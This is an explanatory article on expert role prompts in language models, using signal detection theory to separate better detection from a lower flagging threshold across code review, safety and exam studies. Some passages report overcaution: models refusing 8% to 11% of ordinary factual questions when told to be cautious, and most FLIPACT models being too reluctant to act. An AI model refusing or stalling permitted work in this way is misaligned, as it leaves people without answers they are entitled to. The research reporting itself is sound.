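# Expert role prompts in language models: effects on detection, judgment and style

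## What a role prompt is and what it could change

A role prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who to be, such as "You are a travel writer" or "You are an emergency physician". *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, treats "role prompting" and "persona prompting" as two names for the practice. It credits role prompts with better output on open-ended tasks and, in some cases, higher accuracy on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

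People who have a model review code, contracts or medical notes mostly want accuracy. They give the model an expert role, meaning a profession that fits the task, and expect it to catch problems it would otherwise miss. A model given the role of security researcher may well return more warnings. But extra warnings can come from better detection of flaws or from a lower threshold for warning, and the two look much alike in the model's output.

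### From a prompt to an answer

A prompt is the input that a person or program gives a model. The model processes text as tokens, which are pieces of about four characters each. Google's *Prompt design strategies* describes two stages in producing an answer. First, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. In Google's example, the tokens that could follow "The dog jumped over the" include "fence" at 0.77, "ledge" at 0.12 and "blanket" at 0.03. Software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and both stages repeat on the longer text until the answer is complete.

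A language model computes P(next token | prompt, answer so far), the probability of each possible next token given the prompt and the answer so far. Adding a role changes the prompt but not the model's weights, the numbers set during training that store its knowledge. The words "You are a security researcher" therefore add no knowledge of security research, and at most they make the model more likely to use what it already has. Schulhoff and colleagues make a similar point about prompts in general. Researchers often speak of a model "learning" from its instructions, when the skill may already have been in the training data and the prompt may only specify the task.

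Because of the random draw, the same prompt can give a good answer on one run and a poor one on the next, so one impressive result after adding a role is weak evidence that the role helped. A fair test needs reruns (further samples from the same model with the same prompt) to show how much answers vary by chance.

Developers usually put the role in a system prompt, which is text that comes before the user's messages and applies to the whole conversation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes it as a place for context, instructions and guidelines, including the model's role and tone. OpenAI uses "developer messages" for this and gives them priority over the user's messages. It compares a developer message to a function definition in a computer program, and a user's message to the values passed to that function.

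A model trained only to predict text will continue a question in any plausible way, perhaps with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, typically on instructions paired with good responses and on judgments of which responses people prefer. After this training, an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish" applies to everything the model writes next. The instruction stays in the text the model uses to compute each new token, so it influences the last paragraph of an answer as well as the first.

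A role prompt can steer a model strongly. Google Cloud warns developers that Gemini 3 will sometimes ignore other instructions in order to keep to its persona. This is a risk when a review needs to be thorough, because a model told to act as a "security researcher" and also to report accounting errors might not report them.

### One request, with and without a role

Here is a function from an invented billing program:

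```python
def get_invoice(db, user, invoice_id):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = {invoice_id}")
```

A developer can send it to a model with either of these requests:

- Plain prompt: "Is this code vulnerable? Answer in only Yes or No."
- Role prompt: "You are a security researcher. Is this code vulnerable? Answer in only Yes or No."

The two sentences come from different experiments. Purba and colleagues used the question and Khare and colleagues used the role, according to *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection and Repair* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a review of 58 papers. Other teams told the model to act as "a vulnerability scanner" or called it an experienced developer. The review describes the aim as shifting the model from the operating mode of a general language model to that of a vulnerability detector. It found no consensus on how best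 to word even the task itself.

The function has two flaws. It pastes `invoice_id` straight into a database command, so an attacker who controls that value can add their own commands (SQL injection). It also receives a `user` but never checks that the invoice belongs to that user, which could let one customer open another's bill. The injection is a textbook case, but the missing check is harder to spot because it leaves no line that looks wrong.

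One argument that a role prompt could help a model starts from the training data. Google Cloud likens a language model to "a sophisticated autocompletion tool". If security researchers write better analyses of code than the average author, a prompt that resembles the opening of such an analysis should draw a better continuation. Schulhoff and colleagues cite loosely related evidence that prompts perform better when their examples follow a format common in the training data. But expert writing differs in tone and vocabulary as well as accuracy, and a model could pick up the tone alone. Also, many people who claim expertise online don't have it. Instruction training presumably pushes a model towards good answers even without a job title, so adding one would help less.

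The other argument is that a role implies what to look for. A security researcher, for example, already knows to look for injection and access checks. If the role is shorthand for a list like this, a checklist prompt, which names the problems outright, should work as well and possibly better. Khare and colleagues named types of vulnerability in some of their requests. An experiment can therefore distinguish the two arguments by comparing a role prompt with a checklist that has no role. If the model finds as many problems with the checklist as with the role, the role was only a shorter way of giving it the checklist.

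### What the laboratories advise

Anthropic now recommends role prompts less strongly than it once did. An earlier guide called role prompting "the most powerful way to use system prompts", listed "enhanced accuracy" first among its benefits, and warned that without a role Claude "might miss critical issues" in a legal contract. By November 2025, Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) described heavy-handed role prompting as often unnecessary with modern models. It recommends "You are a helpful assistant" over a world-renowned expert who never makes mistakes. In many cases, it says, stating the perspective is better still, which is close to the checklist argument. For example, a prompt can ask for an analysis of a portfolio that focuses on risk tolerance and long-term growth, without mentioning a financial advisor.

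Anthropic's current advice is milder than either. *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends a role because it "focuses Claude's behavior and tone", and adds that a single sentence makes a difference. The passage does not claim that a role improves accuracy.

OpenAI has to some extent returned to role prompts. Its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which the programmer Simon Willison linked to in April 2026 (Willison 2026), suggests a prompt that opens with one or two sentences on the model's "function, context, and job". The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* presents this as an answer to developers who had dismissed roles as useless or even harmful. The suggested opening is closer to a job description than to a credential. The guide also separates personality, which governs how the assistant sounds, from collaboration style, which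 governs how it works, including when it checks its work and how it handles uncertainty.

OpenAI still advises developers using the newer GPT-6 Astra for coding to define the agent's role, responsibilities and tools, and the tests it must run. The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* covers initiative, instruction following, writing style, delegation and testing, but not expert roles.

Google Cloud lists the persona as an optional part of a prompt and says it also affects style and tone. Google also tells developers to remove flattery and artificial pressure, which helped some early models but now often make results worse. A line like "You are the world's greatest security researcher" is close to flattery, though Google does not discuss that example.

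None of the three companies supports its advice on roles with a count of the errors found with and without a role. OpenAI and Google both urge developers to test prompts on their own tasks. That is sensible, but developers still have to decide what the test should measure.

### Four possible effects

A role could change which knowledge a model uses. The model may have learned a lot about SQL injection and still answer "No" when asked about the billing function, because nothing in the request prompted it to use that knowledge. If "security researcher" makes the model more likely to use it, the answer improves for the reason most people have in mind when they write the role.

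A role prompt could change which problems the model looks for. Under the plain prompt, the model might examine only the database command, while under the role it might also check whether the code limits who can see the invoice. It would then find the missing permission check without being any better at judging a given line of code. But focusing on attackers could also make the model overlook that the function does not sensibly handle an invoice that doesn't exist.

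A role prompt could also change the threshold, meaning how much evidence the model needs before it raises a flag. Suppose another part of the program ensures that `invoice_id` is a whole number. The injection is then impossible, but a reviewer who sees only these two lines cannot know that, so the answer, "Yes" or "No", depends on how the reviewer treats the doubt. One prompt in the review by Zhou and colleagues sets the threshold explicitly by telling the model to output "no" if uncertain. A role might shift the threshold without any explicit instruction to do so.

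In an invented example, 20 of 100 functions have a flaw. With a plain prompt, the model flags 10 of the flawed functions and 8 of the 80 sound ones. With the role prompt, it flags 15 and 24. The hit rate, the share of flawed functions it flags, rises from 50% to 75%, but the false-alarm rate, the share of sound functions it flags, also rises, from 10% to 30%. Reporting only the hit rate would make the role look like a success. The standard formulas for sensitivity and threshold show that a reviewer can produce almost exactly this pattern by flagging more readily, without getting better at telling flawed functions from sound ones.

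Finally, a role could change the wording and confidence of a response. "Consider a parameterised query here" and "Critical vulnerability, do not deploy" can describe the same finding. A busy engineer will pay more attention to the second, and may well conclude that the expert role found more.

The contract example in Anthropic's earlier guide shows how these effects can occur together. With no role, Claude reports that the customer must indemnify the software vendor (cover its losses from legal claims), that damages are capped at $500, and that the agreement "seems standard". Given the role of general counsel at a large technology company, it reports the same two clauses, calls each a critical issue and advises against signing. Claude had already found both clauses without the role, so the role changed its judgment of them and its language.

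The plain answer states that the customer keeps its modifications to the software, while the role answer states that the vendor gains joint ownership of them. The role answer may have identified a real problem that the plain answer missed, but Anthropic printed a placeholder instead of the contract, so readers cannot check. The role prompt also mentions that the software will run the company's core data infrastructure, and that detail alone makes a $500 cap look absurd. Because the example gives only one answer per prompt and the prompts differ in several ways, it cannot show what effect the role had.

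### Several copies of one model

The same uncertainty becomes more serious when a developer builds a panel, in which several model calls judge the same item and the system combines their verdicts. In that earlier guide, Anthropic suggested that a data scientist "might see different insights" than a marketing strategist in the same data. A safety team could likewise hope to get different insights from the same model when it is prompted as a security researcher, a privacy lawyer and a reliability engineer.

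OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model, to divide work among subagents that run in parallel. It also supplies a prompt that encourages any agent to delegate where that could save time or improve quality. A developer can make a review panel by giving each subagent the same file and a different profession, though OpenAI does not present the feature this way.

Mixture of Reasoning Experts, a research system that Schulhoff and colleagues describe, does more to make its members differ. One prompt adds retrieved documents for factual questions, another asks for step-by-step reasoning on mathematics, and a third has the model generate relevant knowledge for common-sense questions. The system then selects an answer by an agreement score. Its "experts" differ in material and method, unlike three prompts that assign different job titles but supply the same file.

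How much a panel gains depends on which of the four effects the roles produce. Suppose three copies each flag half of the real problems and 10% of the sound items, and the system raises an alarm if any copy does. If their errors are unrelated, the panel's coverage, the share of real problems that at least one copy finds, is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the false alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If the roles change only the wording, all three copies flag the same items, so coverage stays at 50% and three agreeing reports provide no more evidence than one.

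If roles change only the threshold for flagging an item, and all the copies rank the items in the same order of suspicion, the copy with the lowest threshold flags everything the others flag. The whole panel then finds only what that copy would have found alone. This result is more misleading because the copies still disagree about which items to flag, which makes the panel look diverse.

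## How to tell better detection from a lower threshold

Signal detection theory separately measures how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed items from sound ones and how readily the reviewer flags items. Psychologists developed it to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, and researchers have since used it in medical diagnosis, eyewitness identification and language model testing. It requires items already known to be flawed or sound and the two rates from the earlier example, which are the hit rate (H) on flawed items and the false-alarm rate (FA) on sound ones.

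### Two curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory models a reviewer as giving each file a suspicion score and flagging every file that scores above a cut-off. Flawed files score higher on average, but the scores overlap because some flawed files look clean and some sound ones look odd. The basic version of the theory assumes that the scores for flawed and sound files form bell curves of equal width.

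Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, the usual unit for the width of a bell curve. The threshold, written c for "criterion", is the position of the cut-off relative to the point halfway between the peaks. A positive c means that the reviewer is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that it flags readily. Nobody needs to see the suspicion scores, because the two rates are enough to work out both quantities:

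d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Subtracting one percentage from the other would count every percentage point equally, even though the last few are the hardest to gain. Going from 50% to 60% takes 0.25 standard deviations, while going from 89% to 99% takes 1.10.

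At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding half an item to the number flagged and one item to the total. The z for a perfect score then depends on the size of the test. It is 1.98 for 20 hits out of 20 and 2.58 for 100 out of 100. When a reviewer catches everything, we can therefore learn little from d′ about whether a new prompt could have helped.

### An example with 200 files

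Suppose a developer has 100 flawed files and 100 sound ones. With the plain prompt, the model flags 60 of the flawed files and 20 of the sound ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ is 1.09 and c is +0.29.

With the role of security researcher, the model flags 80 flawed files and 40 sound ones. It finds a third more flaws, but only because its cut-off has moved. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, d′ is still 1.09, while c has fallen to −0.29. The result is similar for the 100 functions in the earlier example, where d′ is 1.28 without the role and 1.20 with it.

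A real gain in detection would be 80 flawed files and still only 20 sound ones. That gives a d′ of 1.68.

| | Flawed files flagged | Sound files flagged | d′ | c | Correct verdicts | Precision if 10% of files are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.09 | +0.29 | 70% | 25% |
| Role that lowers the threshold | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1.09 | −0.29 | 70% | 18% |
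| Role that improves detection | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.68 | 0 | 80% | 31% |

In the last row c changes too, although the model flags sound files exactly as often as before. It changes because the curve for flawed files has moved away from the curve for sound files, which shifts the midpoint between them. A change in c therefore doesn't by itself prove that a role did nothing useful, and researchers have to report both numbers.

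Precision is the share of flagged files that are flawed, and it depends on how common flaws are. In 1,000 files of which 10% are flawed, the plain prompt produces 60 hits and 180 false alarms, so 25% of its flags are right. The role that lowers the threshold produces 80 hits and 360 false alarms, or 18%. The role that improves detection produces 80 hits and 180 false alarms, or 31%. With the lower threshold, an engineer reads 200 more flagged files than with the plain prompt to find 20 more flaws. That is worthwhile if a missed flaw does more harm than nine false alarms. But the developer might get the same result by telling the model to flag anything doubtful.

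Even when reviewers are very accurate, false alarms can make up a large share of their rejections. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short Python and Java programs. When the models gave only a verdict, they wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs and missed 1.0% of buggy ones. When they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix, they wrongly rejected 5.9% and missed 0.8%. By the formulas, these averages give a d′ of about 4 in both cases, with a slightly lower threshold for rejecting code in the longer task. If 10 programs in 100 are buggy, about a quarter of the rejected programs would be correct with the short prompt, and about a third with the long one.

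### Why a single rate misleads

A reviewer's hit rate, also called recall, can barely change while its behaviour changes a great deal. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. They varied whether a recommendation came with an account of how another assistant had supposedly checked it, and how thorough that account sounded. In the version where customer reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the models rejected 99% of the bad recommendations with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one. The false-alarm rate, the share of good recommendations they rejected, rose from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70% because the models rejected more readily, as shown by the fall in c from −0.94 to −1.58. Their measured ability to tell good recommendations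 from bad ones, d′, rose from 2.42 to 2.68, but this small rise means little when the hit rate is so close to 100%.

Safety tests often report how many harmful requests a model refuses, and that rate has the same weakness. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same harmful and harmless requests under 72 system prompts. They counted refusing a harmful request as a hit and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. All 13 models had a lower threshold for refusing under prompts that put refusal first than under prompts that put answering first. The type of prompt accounted for 29% of the variation in the threshold (c) that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the variation in discriminability (d′). More explicit instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41.

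These prompts show what a system prompt can do, but they set priorities without naming a profession, so the effect of an expert role needs a separate test. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Precision alone doesn't show better detection either, because a reviewer can keep nearly all its comments useful by making few of them. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of code-review tools against known defects, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the defects.

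### Sound items that really test the reviewer

How informative a false-alarm rate is depends on the sound items used to measure it. If every flawed file is long and every sound file is short, a reviewer can score well by flagging long files. The best control is a sound item that resembles a flawed one in everything except the flaw.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built such controls for one kind of error, in which an answer cites a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. They paired each wrong answer with the same answer to a question about an earlier date, when the old standard was still in force. In another control, a newer standard had amended the old one without replacing it. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every citation of an old standard, whatever date the question asked about, so its catch rate alone would have made it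 look like an excellent checker. Shah and colleagues also counted a catch only if the model gave the right reason, since a model can flag a bad answer for an irrelevant reason.

For code, the vulnerable and repaired versions of a program make a natural pair. *Beyond True or False* (2026) compared ten models on such pairs and found that fewer than 30% of responses contained correct reasoning about both versions. Some reviewers describe a defect correctly and then approve the change, so an experiment should record the verdict and the stated reason separately.

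Items labeled sound also need checking, because some are defective. Farrag reused programs from an earlier study and found that the earlier checking code never ran the tests for one group of programs. Even after an audit, 79 programs labeled correct proved defective. When models had to explain and fix, they appeared to reject 20.3% of correct programs under the original scoring, but only 5.9% with corrected labels. Without this correction, a role that helped a model find those hidden defects would have appeared to raise false alarms.

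A test also needs enough sound items. *Sphinx* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing code changes, has 450 buggy changes and 50 bug-free ones in each of five programming languages. Including sound changes is an improvement on many tests, but a reviewer that objected to every change would be right nine times out of ten. In the invented example, with 100 files of each kind, the margin of error on a d′ of 1.09 is about ±0.37. Even the real gain of 0.59 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

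### When the review is open-ended

In most reviews, the model answers one open-ended question instead of a series of yes-or-no questions. A developer gives it a program and asks what is wrong, and it may return several comments or none. Someone who knows the defects can count the hits but can't calculate a false-alarm rate, because nobody can list everything the model was right not to mention. Without that rate, d′ and c can't be calculated.

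A developer can plant known defects in some files and leave matching files unchanged. After someone checks each report, the developer can measure the share of planted defects the model found and the number of false reports per file. Asking for exactly five findings under both prompts also helps, because neither prompt can then score higher by producing more reports. Planted defects may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the hit rate may differ in real code.

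Reruns matter even more here than in yes-or-no tests. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight programs and had several versions of a review system examine each program three times. Two versions used identical prompts in their opening round, yet one found the defect in 15 of 24 attempts and the other in 20. Kwon did not confirm that the model version and settings matched, but the prompt wording did, so a difference of that size in a test of a role may not be due to the role.

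The same study shows why more runs cannot replace more cases. A system that reviewed the code twice found 22 of 24 defects, while a single review found 14. If all 24 attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only 1.7% of the time. But three attempts on the same program tend to succeed or fail together. When Kwon treated each program as one case, the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

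Repeating a review produces more findings even when the prompt stays the same. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical runs of a vulnerability scanner on one software library. On average, three runs produced 75.8% of all the findings from the ten, and five produced 85.7%. Of five vulnerabilities used as a check, a typical run reported one and the ten runs together reported four. A team that compares three reviews using different expert prompts with a single plain review will therefore probably see a gain even if the expert roles have no effect, so the proper comparison is with three plain reviews.

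A longer list of findings is also weak evidence because findings can vary from run to run. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk scanned the same code five times with each of several model set-ups. Of the findings that Snyk's own scanner also reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the other findings, only 14% appeared in all five, and half appeared in only one. Some of these other findings may be real flaws that the scanner missed, but a developer should still check whether a new finding also appears in reruns without the role before crediting the role.

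Rankings are equally fragile. The first version of *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a study of review methods, reported that its preferred method came first in all three runs, but the corrected version reports this for only one.

### What the theory shows about language models

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied signal detection theory to three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. The task was to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones using the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in each answer.

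In one comparison of Llama 3 8B before and after instruction training, sensitivity differed by only 0.055, while the threshold differed by 0.480. This suggests that instruction training mostly changed how readily the model treats an answer as right, and hardly changed how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The comparison covers a single pair of models in an exploratory analysis, so it can't establish whether training has this effect in general.

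When Cacioli raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0, the threshold rose, but so did the chance that a right answer had stronger evidence than a wrong one, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Cacioli had also expected temperature to change only the threshold, since it leaves the model's underlying token scores alone and changes only how software turns them into choices. But a higher temperature changes which answers the model writes, so it affects both the answers being judged and the judgment. The models also answered fewer questions correctly as the temperature rose, with the untrained Llama falling from 59.2% to 33.6% on trivia. Anyone comparing a role with a plain prompt should therefore use the same temperature for both.

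Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied whether an AI agent should act at all, a decision similar to raising a flag. On an existing test of when to use a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on cases that need the tool and its accuracy on cases that don't), 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, so it needs a lower threshold. Phi-3.5-mini needs a higher one, because it used the tool in most cases, including many where it should not have.

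The team then built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about physical situations. One question says that a room is very dry and asks whether using a humidifier is wise. Another asks about the same humidifier in a dangerously wet room. A model needs the same knowledge for both, and only the state of the room changes the answer. A fixed rule scores each action from −3 to +3 by how much closer it brings the situation to normal, and "Yes" is correct for any score above zero. For each of 44 open models, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "Yes" answers at each score:

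P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(ΔU − τ)))

Here ΔU is the score. The steepness of the curve, a, measures sensitivity, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%, measures the threshold.

Sensitivity generally rose with model size within a family. Of the 21 models with well-estimated thresholds, 18 were too reluctant to act. Size did not determine the threshold, since two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral Small had values of +2.18 and −1.10.

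Dong and colleagues also moved the threshold by itself. They shifted the internal activity of four models towards "Yes", then trained an ordinary copy of each to imitate the shifted one. All four became readier to act, with no significant change in sensitivity, and accuracy on new questions rose by one to five points. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity as well, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. On other tests, a shift towards acting generally helped models that had been too cautious but not those that had been too eager. A role that only moves the threshold could likewise help one model and harm another.

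### Where the theory fits poorly

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, but Cacioli found that evidence for right answers varied more than evidence for wrong ones. The slope that measures this, which would be 1 for equal widths, was mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. Suppose a code reviewer's suspicion similarly varied more for flawed files than for sound ones, with a slope of 0.6. If its threshold fell until false alarms rose from 20% to 40%, hits would rise from 60% to only 73%. The d′ calculated with the standard formula would then drop from 1.09 to 0.86, even though only the threshold had changed. Small differences in d′ between a role prompt and a plain prompt are therefore weak evidence of a difference in detection. Asking the reviewer for a confidence rating helps, because each level of confidence can serve as a separate cut-off, and together the cut-offs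 show the shape of the curves.

The theory also assumes that stronger evidence makes a flag more likely. In FLIPACT, the models' answers depended on whether an action helped or harmed, but depended little on how much. Their "Yes" rate jumped between −1 and 0 and was flat on either side. In 9 of the 21 models, the rate never reached 50%, so the threshold was a point on the fitted curve that the actual answers never reached.

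Some apparent caution is a preference for answering "No". Dong and colleagues reversed their question, asking for instance whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "No" meant "act". In four of 16 models, a preference for "No" explained most of the apparent reluctance to act. A test of a reviewer role should therefore ask both whether the code is vulnerable and whether it is safe. It should also measure the threshold on the task itself, because a model's threshold in FLIPACT was essentially uncorrelated with its threshold on the tool-use test (r = −0.01).

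Instructions meant to move only the threshold can also reduce sensitivity. When Cacioli told models to be cautious, the threshold moved by at most 0.11, while sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25 and two models refused 8% to 11% of the questions. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, had more success by telling models how many of the items to expect of each kind. The models judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. When the prompt said that 80% of the texts were by AI instead of 20%, the threshold moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and d′ changed by only 0.14 on average. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the prompt said, so there was almost nothing to measure.

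Some of Laubrock's models had a negative d′. On chat messages, one version of Gemma 3 12B scored −1.09 because it favoured the answer "AI" more strongly for messages written by people than for messages written by an AI. A different threshold can't produce that pattern, because it changes how many messages the model flags but not how it ranks them. A role prompt could help only by changing how the model uses the evidence.

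## Whether an expert role adds knowledge or better reasoning

A multiple-choice exam is a fairly direct test of whether a role changes the knowledge a model uses. The model must answer every question, so it can't raise its score by flagging problems more readily. If "You are a physician" makes a model use more of the medicine it learned in training, its score on medical questions should rise.

### Early successes and missing controls

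The first experiments suggested that expert roles help. In 2023 Xu and colleagues introduced ExpertPrompting, in which a model describes in detail the best person to handle a request, then answers in that role. For a request about deforestation, that person might be an environmental scientist whose work has shaped forest policy. A judge model rated the resulting answers more highly. The same year, Salewski and colleagues found that a model did better on a subject when told to act as an expert in that subject rather than in another. Kong and colleagues (2024) wrote roles by hand for 12 reasoning tests, including the role of a coin for a test about coin flips, and reported better reasoning.

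*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used roles to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which ones. Some, including the one by Salewski and colleagues, didn't compare roles with a plain prompt. Without that comparison, if a physician role beats a historian role on medical questions, the physician role may have helped, the historian role may have hurt, or both.

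Another weakness of ExpertPrompting is its reliance on a judge model. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) had Mistral 7B compare answers it had written in the role of mathematician with answers it had written without the role. It rated the mathematician's answers higher in 68 of 100 comparisons. But when a stronger model graded Mistral on a standard set of maths questions, the role cut its score from 9.05 to 6.10 out of 10. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral had rated long, elaborate answers higher whether or not they were right.

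The gains in reasoning depend on the task. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, ran the 12 reasoning tests again with roles that the model chose for itself. GPT-4's average rose from 76.2% to 84.7%. Nearly three quarters of that gain came from one test, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Its score on that test rose from 19.8% to 92.8%, while the average gain on the other 11 was 2.6 points. GPT-4 could presumably spell the words without a role, and the role may have led it to write out the steps. Llama 3 8B scored about 86% on the same test with or without a role. An instruction to work step by step might have helped GPT-4 just as much, and many current models work that way without being told to.

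### 162 roles and no general gain

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested models from four open families on 2,410 questions in 26 subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each model answered with each of 162 roles and also with no role, a comparison that earlier work had lacked. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Some prompts gave the model the role ("You are a lawyer"), and others told the model it was talking to someone in that role.

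None of the 162 roles beat the plain prompt by a statistically significant margin. Most made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. No role had a measurable effect on Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen2.5 72B, but several lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 70B.

Like Salewski and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that models did better with a role from the same field as the question than with one from another field, but in their tests the difference was only 0.4 percentage points. They also found that models did slightly better when told they were talking to someone in a role than when told to take the role themselves. This fits poorly with the idea that a role works by making the model think as an expert, since mentioning the subject may help as much.

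### Three things a role should do

Luz de Araujo and colleagues asked what a well-behaved model ought to do with a role, and then measured it. They tested nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The tasks contain 21,575 questions with answers that a program can check. They used three measures:

- **Expertise advantage** is accuracy with an expert role minus accuracy with no role. It should not be negative.
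- **Robustness** is the largest loss from an irrelevant detail, either one of 12 names ("Your name is Gustavo") or one of six favourite colours. It should be zero.
- **Fidelity** is the match between the order in which roles should perform and the order in which they do. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

Some expert roles, such as "expert in biology", stayed the same for a whole task. For others, a model read each question and wrote three increasingly specific roles, for example an expert in history, in ancient history and in Minoan civilization.

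The role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best with moderately specialised experts, improving significantly on 37% of tasks and getting worse on none. With the narrowest experts, Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice the share on which it improved. Across all models, the two more specialised kinds of expert produced significant gains, while broad and fixed experts did not. Each step towards a narrower specialty added about 0.8 percentage points. But a narrow role also contains a hint about the question. "Expert in elastic collisions" indicates which part of physics to use, as a checklist would.

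Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more than most expert roles raised it. A name or a colour significantly changed accuracy in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the worst losses were almost 30 points. Part of this comes from the measure, which keeps only the worst result. If names had no systematic effect and each shifted the score at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst of 12 names would still lower it by about 3 points on average. Random variation of that size can't produce a 30-point loss, but a formatting problem might contribute to one, since the scoring program looks for answers in an expected pattern.

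The team also tried telling models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers, and having them answer first without a role and then revise. Both methods made the two largest models more robust but tended to make the smaller models less robust.

### Does a role interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues report a more general decline in performance. They wrote 12 roles, including a mathematician and a software engineer, in versions from about 5 to about 150 tokens long. In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with the shortest roles and 66.3% with the longest. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that a judge model scores from 1 to 10, answers about coding, maths and the humanities also got worse, while writing and data extraction improved. When asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral 7B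 with no role correctly excluded the single losing roll and answered 35/36. In the role of a mathematician, it counted nine losing rolls.

One proposed explanation is that a model learns its facts before instruction training, and a role might push it into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. The same mode would explain why a "safety monitor" role made models refuse harmful requests more often.

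The detailed results don't fit this very well. Hu and colleagues write that accuracy fell in all four of MMLU's subject groups, but their full results for Qwen2.5 7B show no change in science (68.3%) or the humanities (63.6%), the two groups with a matching expert. The entire loss came in the social sciences and a group of miscellaneous subjects. The team had no expert role for those and instead used a description of a "highly capable and genuinely helpful assistant", which names no profession.

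With the same description, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in the social sciences fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a loss of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The test compares the probabilities of the letters A to D straight after the question, without letting the model write anything. The long description may have disrupted the model's choice of letter more than its knowledge.

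Two of the six models were trained to reason using worked solutions from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. On MT-Bench, almost any role raised their scores in reasoning, coding and science, and a matching expert role did no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues infer that the extra text prompts these models to reason more. But each category has only ten questions, and the starting score for one of the largest gains, from 5.10 to 6.55 in coding, had a margin of ±1.2. Averaged over all eight categories, one reasoning model gained 0.22 points with expert roles and the other lost 0.05. Both lost accuracy on MMLU.

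All six models came out between late 2023 and early 2025, and five have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) repeated the MMLU comparison with several newer models and did not find the drop.

| Model | Study | MMLU, no expert role | MMLU, expert role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hu and colleagues | 71.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hu and colleagues | 68.4% | 46.3% |
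| Mistral 7B | Hu and colleagues | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Zhuang and colleagues | 61.1% | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Zhuang and colleagues | 58.8% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Zhuang and colleagues | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Zhuang and colleagues | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | Zhuang and colleagues | 82.2% | 82.4% |
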